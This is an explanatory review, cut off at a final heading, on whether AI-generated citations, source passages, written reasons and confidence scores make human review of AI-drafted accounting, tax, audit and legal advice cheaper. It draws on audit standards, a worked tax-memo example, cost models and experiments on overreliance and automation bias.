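# Do AI-generated explanations reduce the cost of human verification in professional advisory work?

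## What a reviewer checks in AI-assisted advice, and what counts as an explanation

AI-assisted advisory work is accounting, tax, audit, legal or consulting work in which an AI system writes some or all of a draft and a qualified person is responsible for the result. That person has to check whether the draft is correct before relying on it. This verification uses up some of the time that AI drafting saves. Many tools therefore attach an explanation to an answer, meaning anything intended to show why the reader should believe it, such as a link to a regulation, an extract from a contract or a paragraph of reasoning.

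Vendors say that explanations make review quicker. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells research software to tax and accounting firms, argues that an uncited paragraph from a general chatbot "forces the reviewer to start over", while visible citations and a clear rationale let the reviewer confirm the basis and move on to judgment. Whether this is right depends on what the reviewer has to check.

### From preparer to signing partner

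Firms usually review advice in layers. A preparer, often a junior, researches the question and writes the draft. Someone more experienced reviews it, and a partner signs it.

Audit has the most explicit rules. Under *AS 1201*, the supervision standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a reviewer evaluates whether the staff did and documented the work, whether the procedures met their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner may delegate much of this but keeps primary responsibility, and must personally review enough of the file to determine whether the significant judgments were appropriate. *AS 1220* adds an independent reviewer, who must approve the audit report before the firm lets the client use it.

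AI-drafted work goes through the same chain of review. At RSM, a large accounting firm, the person who ran the tool reviews its output first, then a senior on the project, then a manager, director or partner, according to Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*. Tax experts also review the tax position papers that RSM's models draft, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Audit firms likewise said in the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) that whoever uses the tool remains responsible for the work and that supervisors apply the same diligence as before.

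The same diligence probably gives less assurance than it used to, though. A human preparer who cites a regulation has normally found and read it, so the draft has been checked once before it reaches the reviewer. With an AI draft, possibly nobody has read the regulation. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, similarly argues that the effort of producing a plausible scientific paper used to work as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened the filter without making verification comparably easier. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), also about research, adds that the checks an author skips pass to the reviewer. Neither work concerns tax or law, but small firms in Kenya and Nigeria describe much the same shift in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026). Participants spent less effort producing text and more making it safe to send to a client.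 One legal partner had a librarian check legislation against the Gazette, the official record.

Reviewers of AI output also lose cues about where errors are likely. *AS 1201* tells supervisors to take account of each team member's knowledge, skill and ability, and a manager who has worked with a junior for a year knows where that junior tends to slip. Juniors also say when they are unsure. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* points out that AI output is equally polished whether it is right or wrong. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, writes that AI "severs confidence from correctness". Both are practitioners' opinions without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

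### Six questions about one tax memo

For example, a self-employed accountant in the United States spends a year taking evening law classes, and an AI tool drafts a memo for the accountant's tax adviser. According to the memo, the client may deduct $16,500 of course costs because Treasury Regulation § 1.162-5 allows a deduction for education that maintains or improves the skills a person's business requires. The citation is a working link. The reviewer has six questions about the memo.

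1. Does the authority exist? It does. One click settles this, where an unlinked citation would need a search.
2. Is it in force? A link to a maintained database shows the current text, while a link to a stored copy may not. Even the current text can mislead, because a later statute can override a regulation without altering a word of it. This one still covers employees, although since 2018 Congress has denied most of them a deduction for unreimbursed work expenses. The client is self-employed, so the memo survives.
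3. Does the text support the claim? The words about maintaining or improving skills are there, in paragraph (a).
4. Does it fit the client's facts? The regulation cannot settle that. The enrolment papers can, and they show a law degree, where the memo assumed a few classes in tax law.
5. Is there contrary authority that the memo leaves out? Paragraph (b) of the same regulation refuses the deduction for study that leads to qualifying the taxpayer for a new trade or business. One of its own examples is a person in another profession, such as accounting, who attends law school at night. The client gets no deduction.
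6. Is the arithmetic right? The invoices show two terms at $7,400 and $1,250 of books, which makes $16,050. Somewhere two digits changed places.

The memo passes the first three questions and is still wrong. Links help mainly with those three, because a reviewer can answer them by reading the linked source. They help a little with the rest, though a tool can't link to an authority it failed to find. A reviewer who opens the whole regulation may read on into paragraph (b), and a link to the client's invoices makes the sum easier to redo.

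Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, make a related distinction for accounting work generally. A person can check some outputs by tracing them to a source or recomputing them, while others require a choice between defensible assumptions or competing readings. The sum is of the first kind and most disputes about fit are of the second, where a reviewer's experience matters most.

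Official guidance covers most of this list. An alert from the US tax authority's Office of Professional Responsibility, reprinted in *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026), tells practitioners to verify facts, citations and calculations, read the cases, and relate the law to the facts. It does not mention contrary authority. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, comes closer in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which lists omissions among five faults of language-model output, along with hallucinations (fabricated information), distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. In one worked example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes and cites the minutes for every part of the summary. The hypothetical firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete as well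 as accurate.

### Citations, passages, reasons and scores

The simplest explanation is a citation that only names or links to a document. The reviewer still has to find the relevant passage, which takes longer in a 200-page contract than in a two-page regulation.

A source passage removes that search by showing an extract from the original beside the claim. However, the tool chooses where the extract begins and ends, so it can leave out text that matters. For example, paragraph (a) of the education regulation opens by excluding the kinds of study that paragraph (b) describes. An extract that starts a line later, at "maintains or improves skills", is accurate but omits that exclusion.

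Tools that search documents before answering use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first splits the documents into passages and gives each one an identifier. When a user asks a question, a search component ranks the passages against it and copies the best few into the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The model then writes its answer, with instructions to attach an identifier to each claim, and the software turns the identifiers into links. The FRC expects a model to fabricate less when it must cite something for everything it includes. But the link shows only which passage the model attached to the claim. A reviewer still has to check whether the passage supports the claim (question three), and testers have found many cases where it doesn't.

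Finding the right page is also only part of checking a figure. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. A standard keyword-ranking method put the designated page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. A reviewer would still have to find the right cell in the right table and compare the number, period and unit.

A written reason is text that an AI composes to justify or assess an answer. In the tax memo, the AI might write that legal training improves the advice an accountant gives, so the classes improve skills the business requires. Much of the appeal of a written reason is that it addresses question four, which a citation cannot do. But the reviewer has to verify the reason too, because it is also AI output. Huang and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims. The FRC does think written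 reasons can help an audit team understand an output's meaning and scope.

The last kind, a confidence score, is a number or colour that indicates how likely the answer is to be right, and it gives the reviewer nothing to read. Accounting Today's *With AI doing more work, reviewing becomes paramount* describes invoice software from Vic.ai that lets a firm send invoices marked green straight to approval, skipping the accounts-payable review. This saves time by removing a check, which is reasonable only if nearly all green invoices are correct. A firm therefore needs to test the score against known outcomes. A language model's internal probabilities can't replace that test, because they measure how likely each token, or word fragment, is as the model writes. A high probability means that the wording is typical. Huang and colleagues note that it is not the probability that an accounting conclusion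 is correct.

### Minutes, and what they buy

Verification cost is the time and effort a reviewer spends checking AI output. Time alone is a misleading measure because a reviewer can cut it to zero by not checking, so we interpret verification cost together with the detection rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model got 25 defective drafts at each of four limits on lookups, where one lookup checks one line of the draft. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. Its single lookup did better than chance, since a line picked at random would have been the defective one only 15% of the time.

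The reviewer's instructions in that study priced a lookup at 3 minutes and an escaped error at 10 hours. With those prices, the full cost of a review policy is

*minutes spent + (share of drafts that are wrong × share of errors missed × 600 minutes).*

The last two columns below apply this formula to the measured catch rates. They are arithmetic, not further results from the study.

| Lookups | Minutes spent | Errors caught | Full cost if 1 draft in 10 is wrong | Full cost if 1 draft in 50 is wrong |
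|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 60 min | 12 min |
| 1 | 3 | 32% | 44 min | 11 min |
| 3 | 9 | 48% | 40 min | 15 min |
| 9 | 27 | 100% | 27 min | 27 min |

When one draft in ten is wrong, the slowest review is the cheapest, and ranking the four policies by review time would exactly reverse their order by cost. When one in fifty is wrong, a single well-chosen lookup costs the least. The structure of this comparison applies to a tax practice, but the figures do not, because human reviewers will have different catch rates and the prices are invented.

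Suppose a firm buys a tool that shows source passages, and review time falls from 27 minutes to 9. The reviewer may still make all nine lookups, each taking one minute instead of three, in which case the 18 minutes are a real saving. Or the reviewer may have found the passages reassuring and stopped after three lookups, in which case about half the errors go out to clients. The timesheet shows 9 minutes in both cases, so the firm has to measure the detection rate to know whether the reviewer is checking faster or checking less.

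An explanation's effect matters more when advice passes through several layers of review. Ma observes that every verifier has to identify the main claims, locate the evidence, recover unstated assumptions and check that the evidence supports the claims. If an explanation saves five minutes without weakening the check, the preparer, the manager and the partner can each save that time. But an explanation that gives false reassurance can make all three less careful.

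### Trusting too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or discounting one that is right. Both terms describe outcomes regardless of cause, so a reviewer who accepts a wrong memo after diligently checking it for an hour has still overrelied on it.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, is one possible cause. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid when it is wrong, as when the adviser copies $16,500 into the tax return because the memo gives that figure. In an error of omission, a person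 misses a problem because the aid did not raise it, as when the adviser never reads paragraph (b) because the memo does not mention it. Errors of omission are concentrated in question five.

The idea came out of research on aviation and medicine, which relied on automated aids long before accountants did. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, says autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because imperfect guidance made crews complacent. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, participants made both errors, missing mistakes that the software had not flagged and acting on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing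 errors, so ignoring the software would not have solved the problem. The paper says verification is key to telling correct alerts from wrong ones, but reports that the interventions tested so far, including those aimed at verification, had achieved little.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Huang and colleagues cite experiments that found it among auditors, and warn that a compulsory checkpoint meant to curb deference could also lead people to reject sound advice. A reviewer who discards every AI memo and starts again will never pass on an AI error, but will save no time. A fair test of an explanation therefore has to include both correct and incorrect drafts.

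## When an explanation should make checking cheaper, in theory

A reviewer with an AI draft can accept it, verify it, or set it aside and do the work from scratch. Most theory about explanations assumes that the reviewer chooses by comparing the time and effort each option takes. If verifying the draft takes nearly as long as redoing the work, few people will verify it, and an explanation that doesn't make verification faster won't change that.

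### Relying, redoing and verifying

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed this account to explain why earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. They argue that people choose strategically, though often unconsciously, rather than following ingrained mental shortcuts, as some researchers had suggested. People compare the effort each option takes with the benefit they expect from it. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort but lets through every error the AI makes. On a hard task, working alone takes the most effort, while the effort of verifying depends on the explanation.

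On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough to be more worthwhile than simply accepting it. Many explanations in the earlier experiments probably didn't do this. For example, reading an AI's argument about a comprehension passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four possible exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, either a route drawn on the maze or the same route in words ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could find the error. The five studies involved 731 people recruited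 online. Some groups counted in more than one study, so the participant numbers below add up to more than 731.

| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a drawn route | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Drawn route or written directions | Less overreliance with the drawn route, in medium and large mazes |
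| 3 | 286 | How obvious the explanation made an error | No overreliance at all when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance at 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | About 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions |

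In the fifth study, people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. The software adjusted the lower payment over five choices to estimate when people valued the two options equally. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most, but the preferences matched the other results in that people gave up the most credits for the explanations that saved them the most work.

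The second study is the most useful for advisory tools. The drawn route and the written directions contained the same information, yet in a further analysis the written directions did no better than no explanation. Participants had to translate each word into a step on the maze, and apparently many didn't. Similarly, a page reference to a long contract takes more work to check than an extract beside the claim. However, the written directions differed from the reasons an AI tool writes for a tax position, because anyone who followed the directions to the end, though tedious, would reach the wall.

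The third study provides weaker evidence than its result suggests, because only 15 people saw the blue routes and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Also, software can only change the colour at the wall if it has already detected the error. A tax tool that could detect an error in a memo would presumably correct it rather than highlight it.

In all five studies, a wrong answer always came with a visibly broken explanation, a limitation that matters more for professional work. The tax memo in the previous section was wrong even though its citation was correct, so checking the citation would not have revealed the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were better than real ones, and that they don't know how far the results extend to experts, high stakes or tasks without a correct answer.

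### What makes an explanation checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In their view, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

They compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. Suppose someone has to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once. A route drawn through a maze works the same way, and so does a passage from a trusted encyclopedia stating where Einstein was born.

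Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three, people also gained when they had only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. But Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were known. It's easier to call an explanation verifiable once it has helped, so the pattern illustrates their theory but isn't a strong test of it.

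Their account of how explanations fail fits advisory work well. An AI may support a wrong answer with a credible reason. In their example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences praising the special effects. Those sentences are in the review, but it goes on to call the film terrible. An extract from paragraph (a) of the education regulation could mislead in the same way. An AI may also give a correct answer with a faulty explanation. A reviewer who notices the fault may reject the answer. Even a reviewer who suspects the answer is right has to establish it from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

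Checking some explanations can confirm an answer but can't rule it out. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may lead to the same exit. Similarly, if a cited case doesn't support a claim, a different case might.

Fok and Weld also imagine asking an AI which of a maze's three exits is nearest. The AI picks one and draws the route to it. They expect this drawing to help very little, because the person still has to find the other two routes to compare them, but they expect an explanation showing the shortest route to each exit to help a lot. They did not test this, but many advisory questions have the same structure. A reviewer who wants to know which of two tax rules governs a payment needs to see both. A tool that showed the two rules side by side would save that reviewer more work than one that added a third citation for its answer.

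A mathematical result also supports thinking of explanations as a way to save effort. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal reasoner who already has all the facts of a case and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation computed from those facts and that answer, because processing information can't add to it. Such an explanation is therefore valuable only because real people have limited time, attention and skill. The proof doesn't cover explanations that add information the reviewer lacks, such as an extract from a database the firm doesn't subscribe to.

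But an explanation can affect reviewers without saving them any work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it seem more authoritative or complete. A citation can do both, because it may help reviewers who click on it find an error sooner and make the memo more convincing to those who don't. The cost-benefit account predicts how many reviewers will click, but it needs an extra assumption to explain why the rest might trust the memo more than they would without the citation.

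### Advice with no answer to check

Psychologists who study groups distinguish intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer under agreed rules, from judgmental tasks, which don't. Fok and Weld use this distinction and place tasks with verifiable explanations near the intellective end. Much professional advice involves both kinds of task.

Suppose an AI tool values a company that should generate £1 million in cash next year, growing by 2% a year indefinitely. A standard formula divides next year's cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 9% the company is worth £14.3 million, and at 10% it is worth £12.5 million. The tool uses 9% and attaches a list of similar companies. A reviewer can check the division, trace the £1 million to the accounts and confirm that the companies on the list exist, but can't look up whether 9% is right. The explanation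 makes most of the items in the valuation easy to check, but the discount rate, which affects the value most, remains a matter of judgment. Auditors face this problem with every accounting estimate, and usually test the data, the method and the assumptions separately.

A forecast can eventually be compared with what happened, but a single outcome reveals little about whether the forecast was sound. If a draft gives a client a 70% chance of winning an appeal and the client loses, the 70% may still have been sound. Fok and Weld make this point about predicting whether offenders will reoffend, which depends partly on factors that neither the person nor the AI can observe. A firm could check whether clients win about 70% of the appeals given that chance, but only after many such appeals. Until then, a reviewer can check only whether the forecast takes account of the relevant facts. A written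 reason might be more useful here than it is for a point of law, because it lists assumptions that the reviewer can dispute, though it isn't evidence that they hold.

Clients are less able than reviewers to judge advice. Economists, following Darby and Karni, call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after buying it. For example, a client whose tax return attracts no questions can't tell whether the advice was correct or the tax authority never examined the return. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) attributes the problem to sellers knowing more than buyers and to the difficulty of testing quality. It also notes that buyers generally trust an independent third party more than the seller's own claims.

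*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the standard, pessimistic economic model of these markets to generative AI. It assumes that experts are self-interested and deal with each client only once, so reputation has no influence. Clients expect experts to act in their own financial interest, and they approach one only if the price is low enough.

A firm can halve its checking and still send out a memo that looks exactly the same. Giving the client the source links helps a little, since the client can confirm that a cited regulation exists. But it is hard to know whether the regulation governs the case, which is why the client hired an adviser. Clients therefore can't do much to enforce careful checking, and the pressure has to come from liability, regulators or professional standards. How strongly that pressure affects the individual reviewer is a separate question.

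### The reviewer's interests and the firm's

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who cares about errors, but less than the institution does. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort (from 0 to 1) spent verifying the AI's output.

A detection function, φ(*s*), gives the share of the AI's errors that the worker finds at each level of effort. It starts at zero and rises ever more slowly, because the first few checks find the obvious errors. The cost of verification, V(*s*), rises with effort, and in the general model it rises ever faster, since deeper checks mean recomputing figures or consulting specialists. When the worker finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. If *h* is the worker's own chance of getting the task right and *a* is the AI's chance, then

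*chance of success = (1 − d) × h + d × [a + (1 − a) × φ(s) × h].*

The last term covers tasks where the AI fails, the worker notices, and the worker then gets it right. Similarly, if doing the task by hand costs *C* and running the AI costs nothing,

*cost = (1 − d) × C + d × [V(s) + (1 − a) × φ(s) × C].*

The worker's utility is the benefit of success times its probability, minus the loss from failure times its probability, minus the cost of the worker's effort. The institution's utility has the same form, but the institution usually gains more from success, loses more from failure, and bears only part of the effort cost. In the paper's example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears 30% of the effort cost.

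Depending on ability, a worker does best by doing everything by hand, delegating without checking, or delegating with checking. Both formulas are straight lines in *d*, so if delegating is slightly better than working by hand, delegating every task is better still. The best choice is therefore always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in ability can change the whole workflow.

With the paper's illustrative parameters, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. A worker who needs 1 unit of effort to do a task by hand does everything by hand until their skill at finding AI errors reaches about 0.35 on the paper's scale. The worker then jumps to delegating every task, spends about three quarters of the maximum effort on verification, and catches 35% of the AI's errors. The worker saves a little effort and is no worse off, but the institution's overall success rate falls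 from 75% to 74.1%. The loss is larger with a slower worker, who needs 2 units of effort to do a task by hand. If that worker's verification skill is below about 0.17, their best choice is to delegate everything and check nothing, and success falls to 65%.

In this model, an explanation would lower the verification cost or improve the detection function. Either change makes checked delegation more attractive, which helps if people would otherwise have delegated without checking. But it can also lead people who would otherwise have done the research by hand to delegate before the explanation is good enough to make up for the AI's extra errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi find this effect when verification skill improves, and a similar one when the AI improves. A more accurate AI can lower quality because people who are poor at checking become more willing to delegate.

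Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also show how to estimate their model's parameters from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading succeeded only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone, and the AI in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time and succeeded in 39.5%. Under their model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. They present the exercise as an illustration, and data from one clinician can't validate the theory.

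### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows what the difference in interests does to the choice of explanation. Suppose 10% of a firm's AI drafts contain an error, and a reviewer can check a draft in one of three ways. All the figures are invented. For each method,

*net gain = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a missed error − cost of checking.*

| Method | Cost of checking | Errors caught | Firm's net gain (a missed error costs 500) | Reviewer's net gain (a missed error costs 200) |
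|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Full re-research | 40 | 90% | 5 | −22 |
| Source passages | 15 | 85% | 27.5 | 2 |
| Written reason | 5 | 40% | 15 | 3 |

The firm does best if the reviewer uses source passages, which catch nearly as many errors as full re-research at less than half the cost. But a missed error hurts the reviewer less than the firm, so the reviewer does slightly better by reading the written reason instead. That choice costs the firm 12.5 units per draft and lets six wrong drafts in every hundred reach clients, compared with 1.5 in every hundred with the passages.

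If the tool provided only passages, the reviewer would use them, because a gain of 2 is better than nothing. Adding the written reason therefore makes the firm worse off, even though reading it is better than not checking at all.

Small changes can also switch the reviewer back to the passages. If a better layout cuts the cost of checking passages from 15 to 13, the reviewer gains 4 from them, one more than from the written reason, and the detection rate rises from 40% to 85%. The firm could achieve the same by raising the reviewer's own cost for a missed error above about 222, for instance through performance reviews. It could also pay for evidence of checking. In the model of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, rewarding verification that the institution can observe increases the amount of checked delegation.

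The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking with a written reason catches only 40% of errors. If it caught more than 65%, the firm would prefer it too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gives some support for the direction of the assumption. It found that both kinds of explanation sped up checking, but that written ones were associated with poorer error detection.

The stakes and the error rate affect the net gains only through their product. If the AI improves until only 4% of drafts are wrong, the firm's net gains become −22, 2 and 3, the same as the reviewer's were, and the firm should also prefer the written reason. Below an error rate of 2.5%, none of the three methods is worth its cost. At the original 10% error rate, full re-research is the best choice if a missed error would cost more than 5,000.

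Some overreliance is therefore compatible with a sensible policy. Fok and Weld make a similar point with a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They consider it appropriate for the person to follow the AI when unsure, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, because the person couldn't have known and the strategy was good. They would judge reliance by each party's expected accuracy, not by the outcome of a single case. This standard is difficult for a firm to apply because it requires knowing the AI's error rate on the firm's own work.

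### Cheap drafts and scarce reviewers

The example concerns one draft. AI also makes drafts more numerous, and someone has to check all of them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience. They write the second cost as

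*cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience,*

where feedback time is how long it takes for the truth to emerge. For a computer program that won't run, it is milliseconds. For a venture capital investment, it is years. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experts also charge more. If someone with twice the experience commands three times the wage, verification by that person costs half as much again.

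In this framework, a firm can safely automate a task only if automation costs less than human labour and verification costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most it will pay for safety. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI for these tasks anyway when someone else bears most of the harm, and they class corporate strategy as too expensive to verify. Strict liability and insurance requirements would make companies pay for failures and so raise the verification budget, which is 500 in the worked example.

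Feedback time probably overstates the difficulty of checking legal and tax work, though. A tax authority may not examine a return for years, but a competent reviewer can read the regulation right away. Catalini and colleagues would reply that the reviewer remains liable throughout those years, and that the firm is paying for someone to bear that risk. That is true, but the firm bore the same risk when a junior wrote the memo. Their formula fits a valuation or a market-entry plan better, because no text can show whether it was right before the outcome is known. Source passages reduce the time spent reading, but they don't shorten the wait for that outcome.

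Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a related conclusion with a simpler model, in which a person must inspect a fixed fraction of the AI's output, so twice the output needs twice the checking. Better tools reduce the effort per item, but total effort still grows in proportion to output. If source passages cut the time to check a claim from three minutes to one, and the firm then produces three times as many memos, its reviewers are as busy as before. Liang admits that the proportionality is largely built into the assumptions. It doesn't hold where a machine can check the output, as with software that has automated tests or mathematics with formal proofs. In advisory work, a machine can check little besides the arithmetic.

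A firm might have a second AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can produce false confidence, because two AI systems may share blind spots. If the second AI misses the same exceptions as the one that drafted the advice, using it would lower the measured cost of verification without making the advice safer.

### Do reviewers really weigh costs?

All of these models assume that people respond sensibly to incentives, at least on average. The fourth maze study supports this assumption, because a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a made-up disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target, and read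 that it was life-threatening. The second group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong answers.

The experiment was small, but the result is a problem for any firm that hopes to fix overreliance by reminding reviewers of their liability. It may differ from the maze study's result because extra effort is more useful in a maze. Tracing a path through a maze shows whether the AI was right, while staring longer at an ambiguous X-ray may only make someone less certain. Johnson suggests that this uncertainty, under pressure, led people to defer to the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites earlier work showing that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort produces better results. If this difference explains the results, higher stakes should help a reviewer who has the source passage and could backfire for one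 who has only a discount rate and a paragraph defending it. Nobody has tested this directly in the two settings, and Johnson's participants received no explanations.

The models also tend to leave out the option of giving no answer. An adviser can tell a client that the law is unsettled, and sometimes should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that financial incentives made people rely less on AI advice and answer more accurately, but did not make them as willing to withhold judgment as when no AI was available. Incentives therefore had part of the effect that the cost-benefit account predicts, but the account doesn't explain why the mere presence of an AI answer made people less willing to withhold judgment.

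Another objection is that reviewers don't know the numbers they are supposed to weigh. In the worked example, a reviewer who believes only 5% of drafts are wrong would expect to lose 6.5 units by checking passages and 1 unit by reading the written reason, so would not check at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi add mistaken beliefs to their model and find that overestimating the AI increases the harm from delegation, while underestimating it leads to more work by hand.

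*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) relaxes the assumption of rationality further. People in this model have the same three options but don't always choose the best one. Their probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. In the worked example, with the model's decisiveness parameter set at 1, the reviewer reads the written reason 71% of the time, uses the passages 26% of the time, and otherwise skips the check. The average detection rate is about 50%, and it changes gradually as costs change instead of jumping.

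People in that model also learn about the AI from experience. Checking an answer shows them how good it was, while using it unchecked teaches them less and makes the AI look better than it is. A reviewer who stops checking therefore stops finding the errors that would be a reason to start again.

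## Experiments on AI-written reasons

The worked example in the previous section was based on the assumption that reviewers who read an AI's written reason catch 40% of its errors. Researchers measure such rates by giving two groups the same AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and showing the AI's reasons to only one group. If the group with reasons accepts more recommendations, both right and wrong, the reasons have made people more trusting, but if it accepts fewer wrong ones, the reasons have helped people check the recommendations.

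### Early experiments, and the price of thinking first

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, people judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as often as an unaided person, so people had to work out when to trust it. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the answer to the logic question.

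The explanations did not make people more accurate overall. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, as explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books and learned to be wary.

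The researchers measured accuracy rather than speed, but they also asked participants how they had used the AI. On the review tasks, about 30% of those who mentioned using the explanations said the highlights helped them read faster, and about 17% had used them to check the AI's answer. On the logic questions, only 2% had used them to check the answer. Reading faster is risky if the highlights leave out the decisive sentence, as in Fok and Weld's film-review example.

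Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an answer, which is called cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

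| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Explanation with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled people's success rate, but people with no AI still did much better. No version of the experiment showed the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the suggestion alone may be why people did worse with the AI.

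The 8% is hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit account, because these errors were easy to find. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and whenever the AI was wrong, the main source of carbohydrate was missing from the list. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph. But their pay depended little on their answers. They earned a flat $2.50, and only the best performer in each batch got a $3 bonus.

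Cognitive forcing has drawbacks. Participants rated the forced versions as more complex, and people who liked and trusted the software more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues did not compare completion times, but a 30-second wait on every question clearly adds time. Answering first would take an adviser far longer, since forming an independent view of a tax question requires most of the research that the AI draft was supposed to save.

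### Reasons from language models

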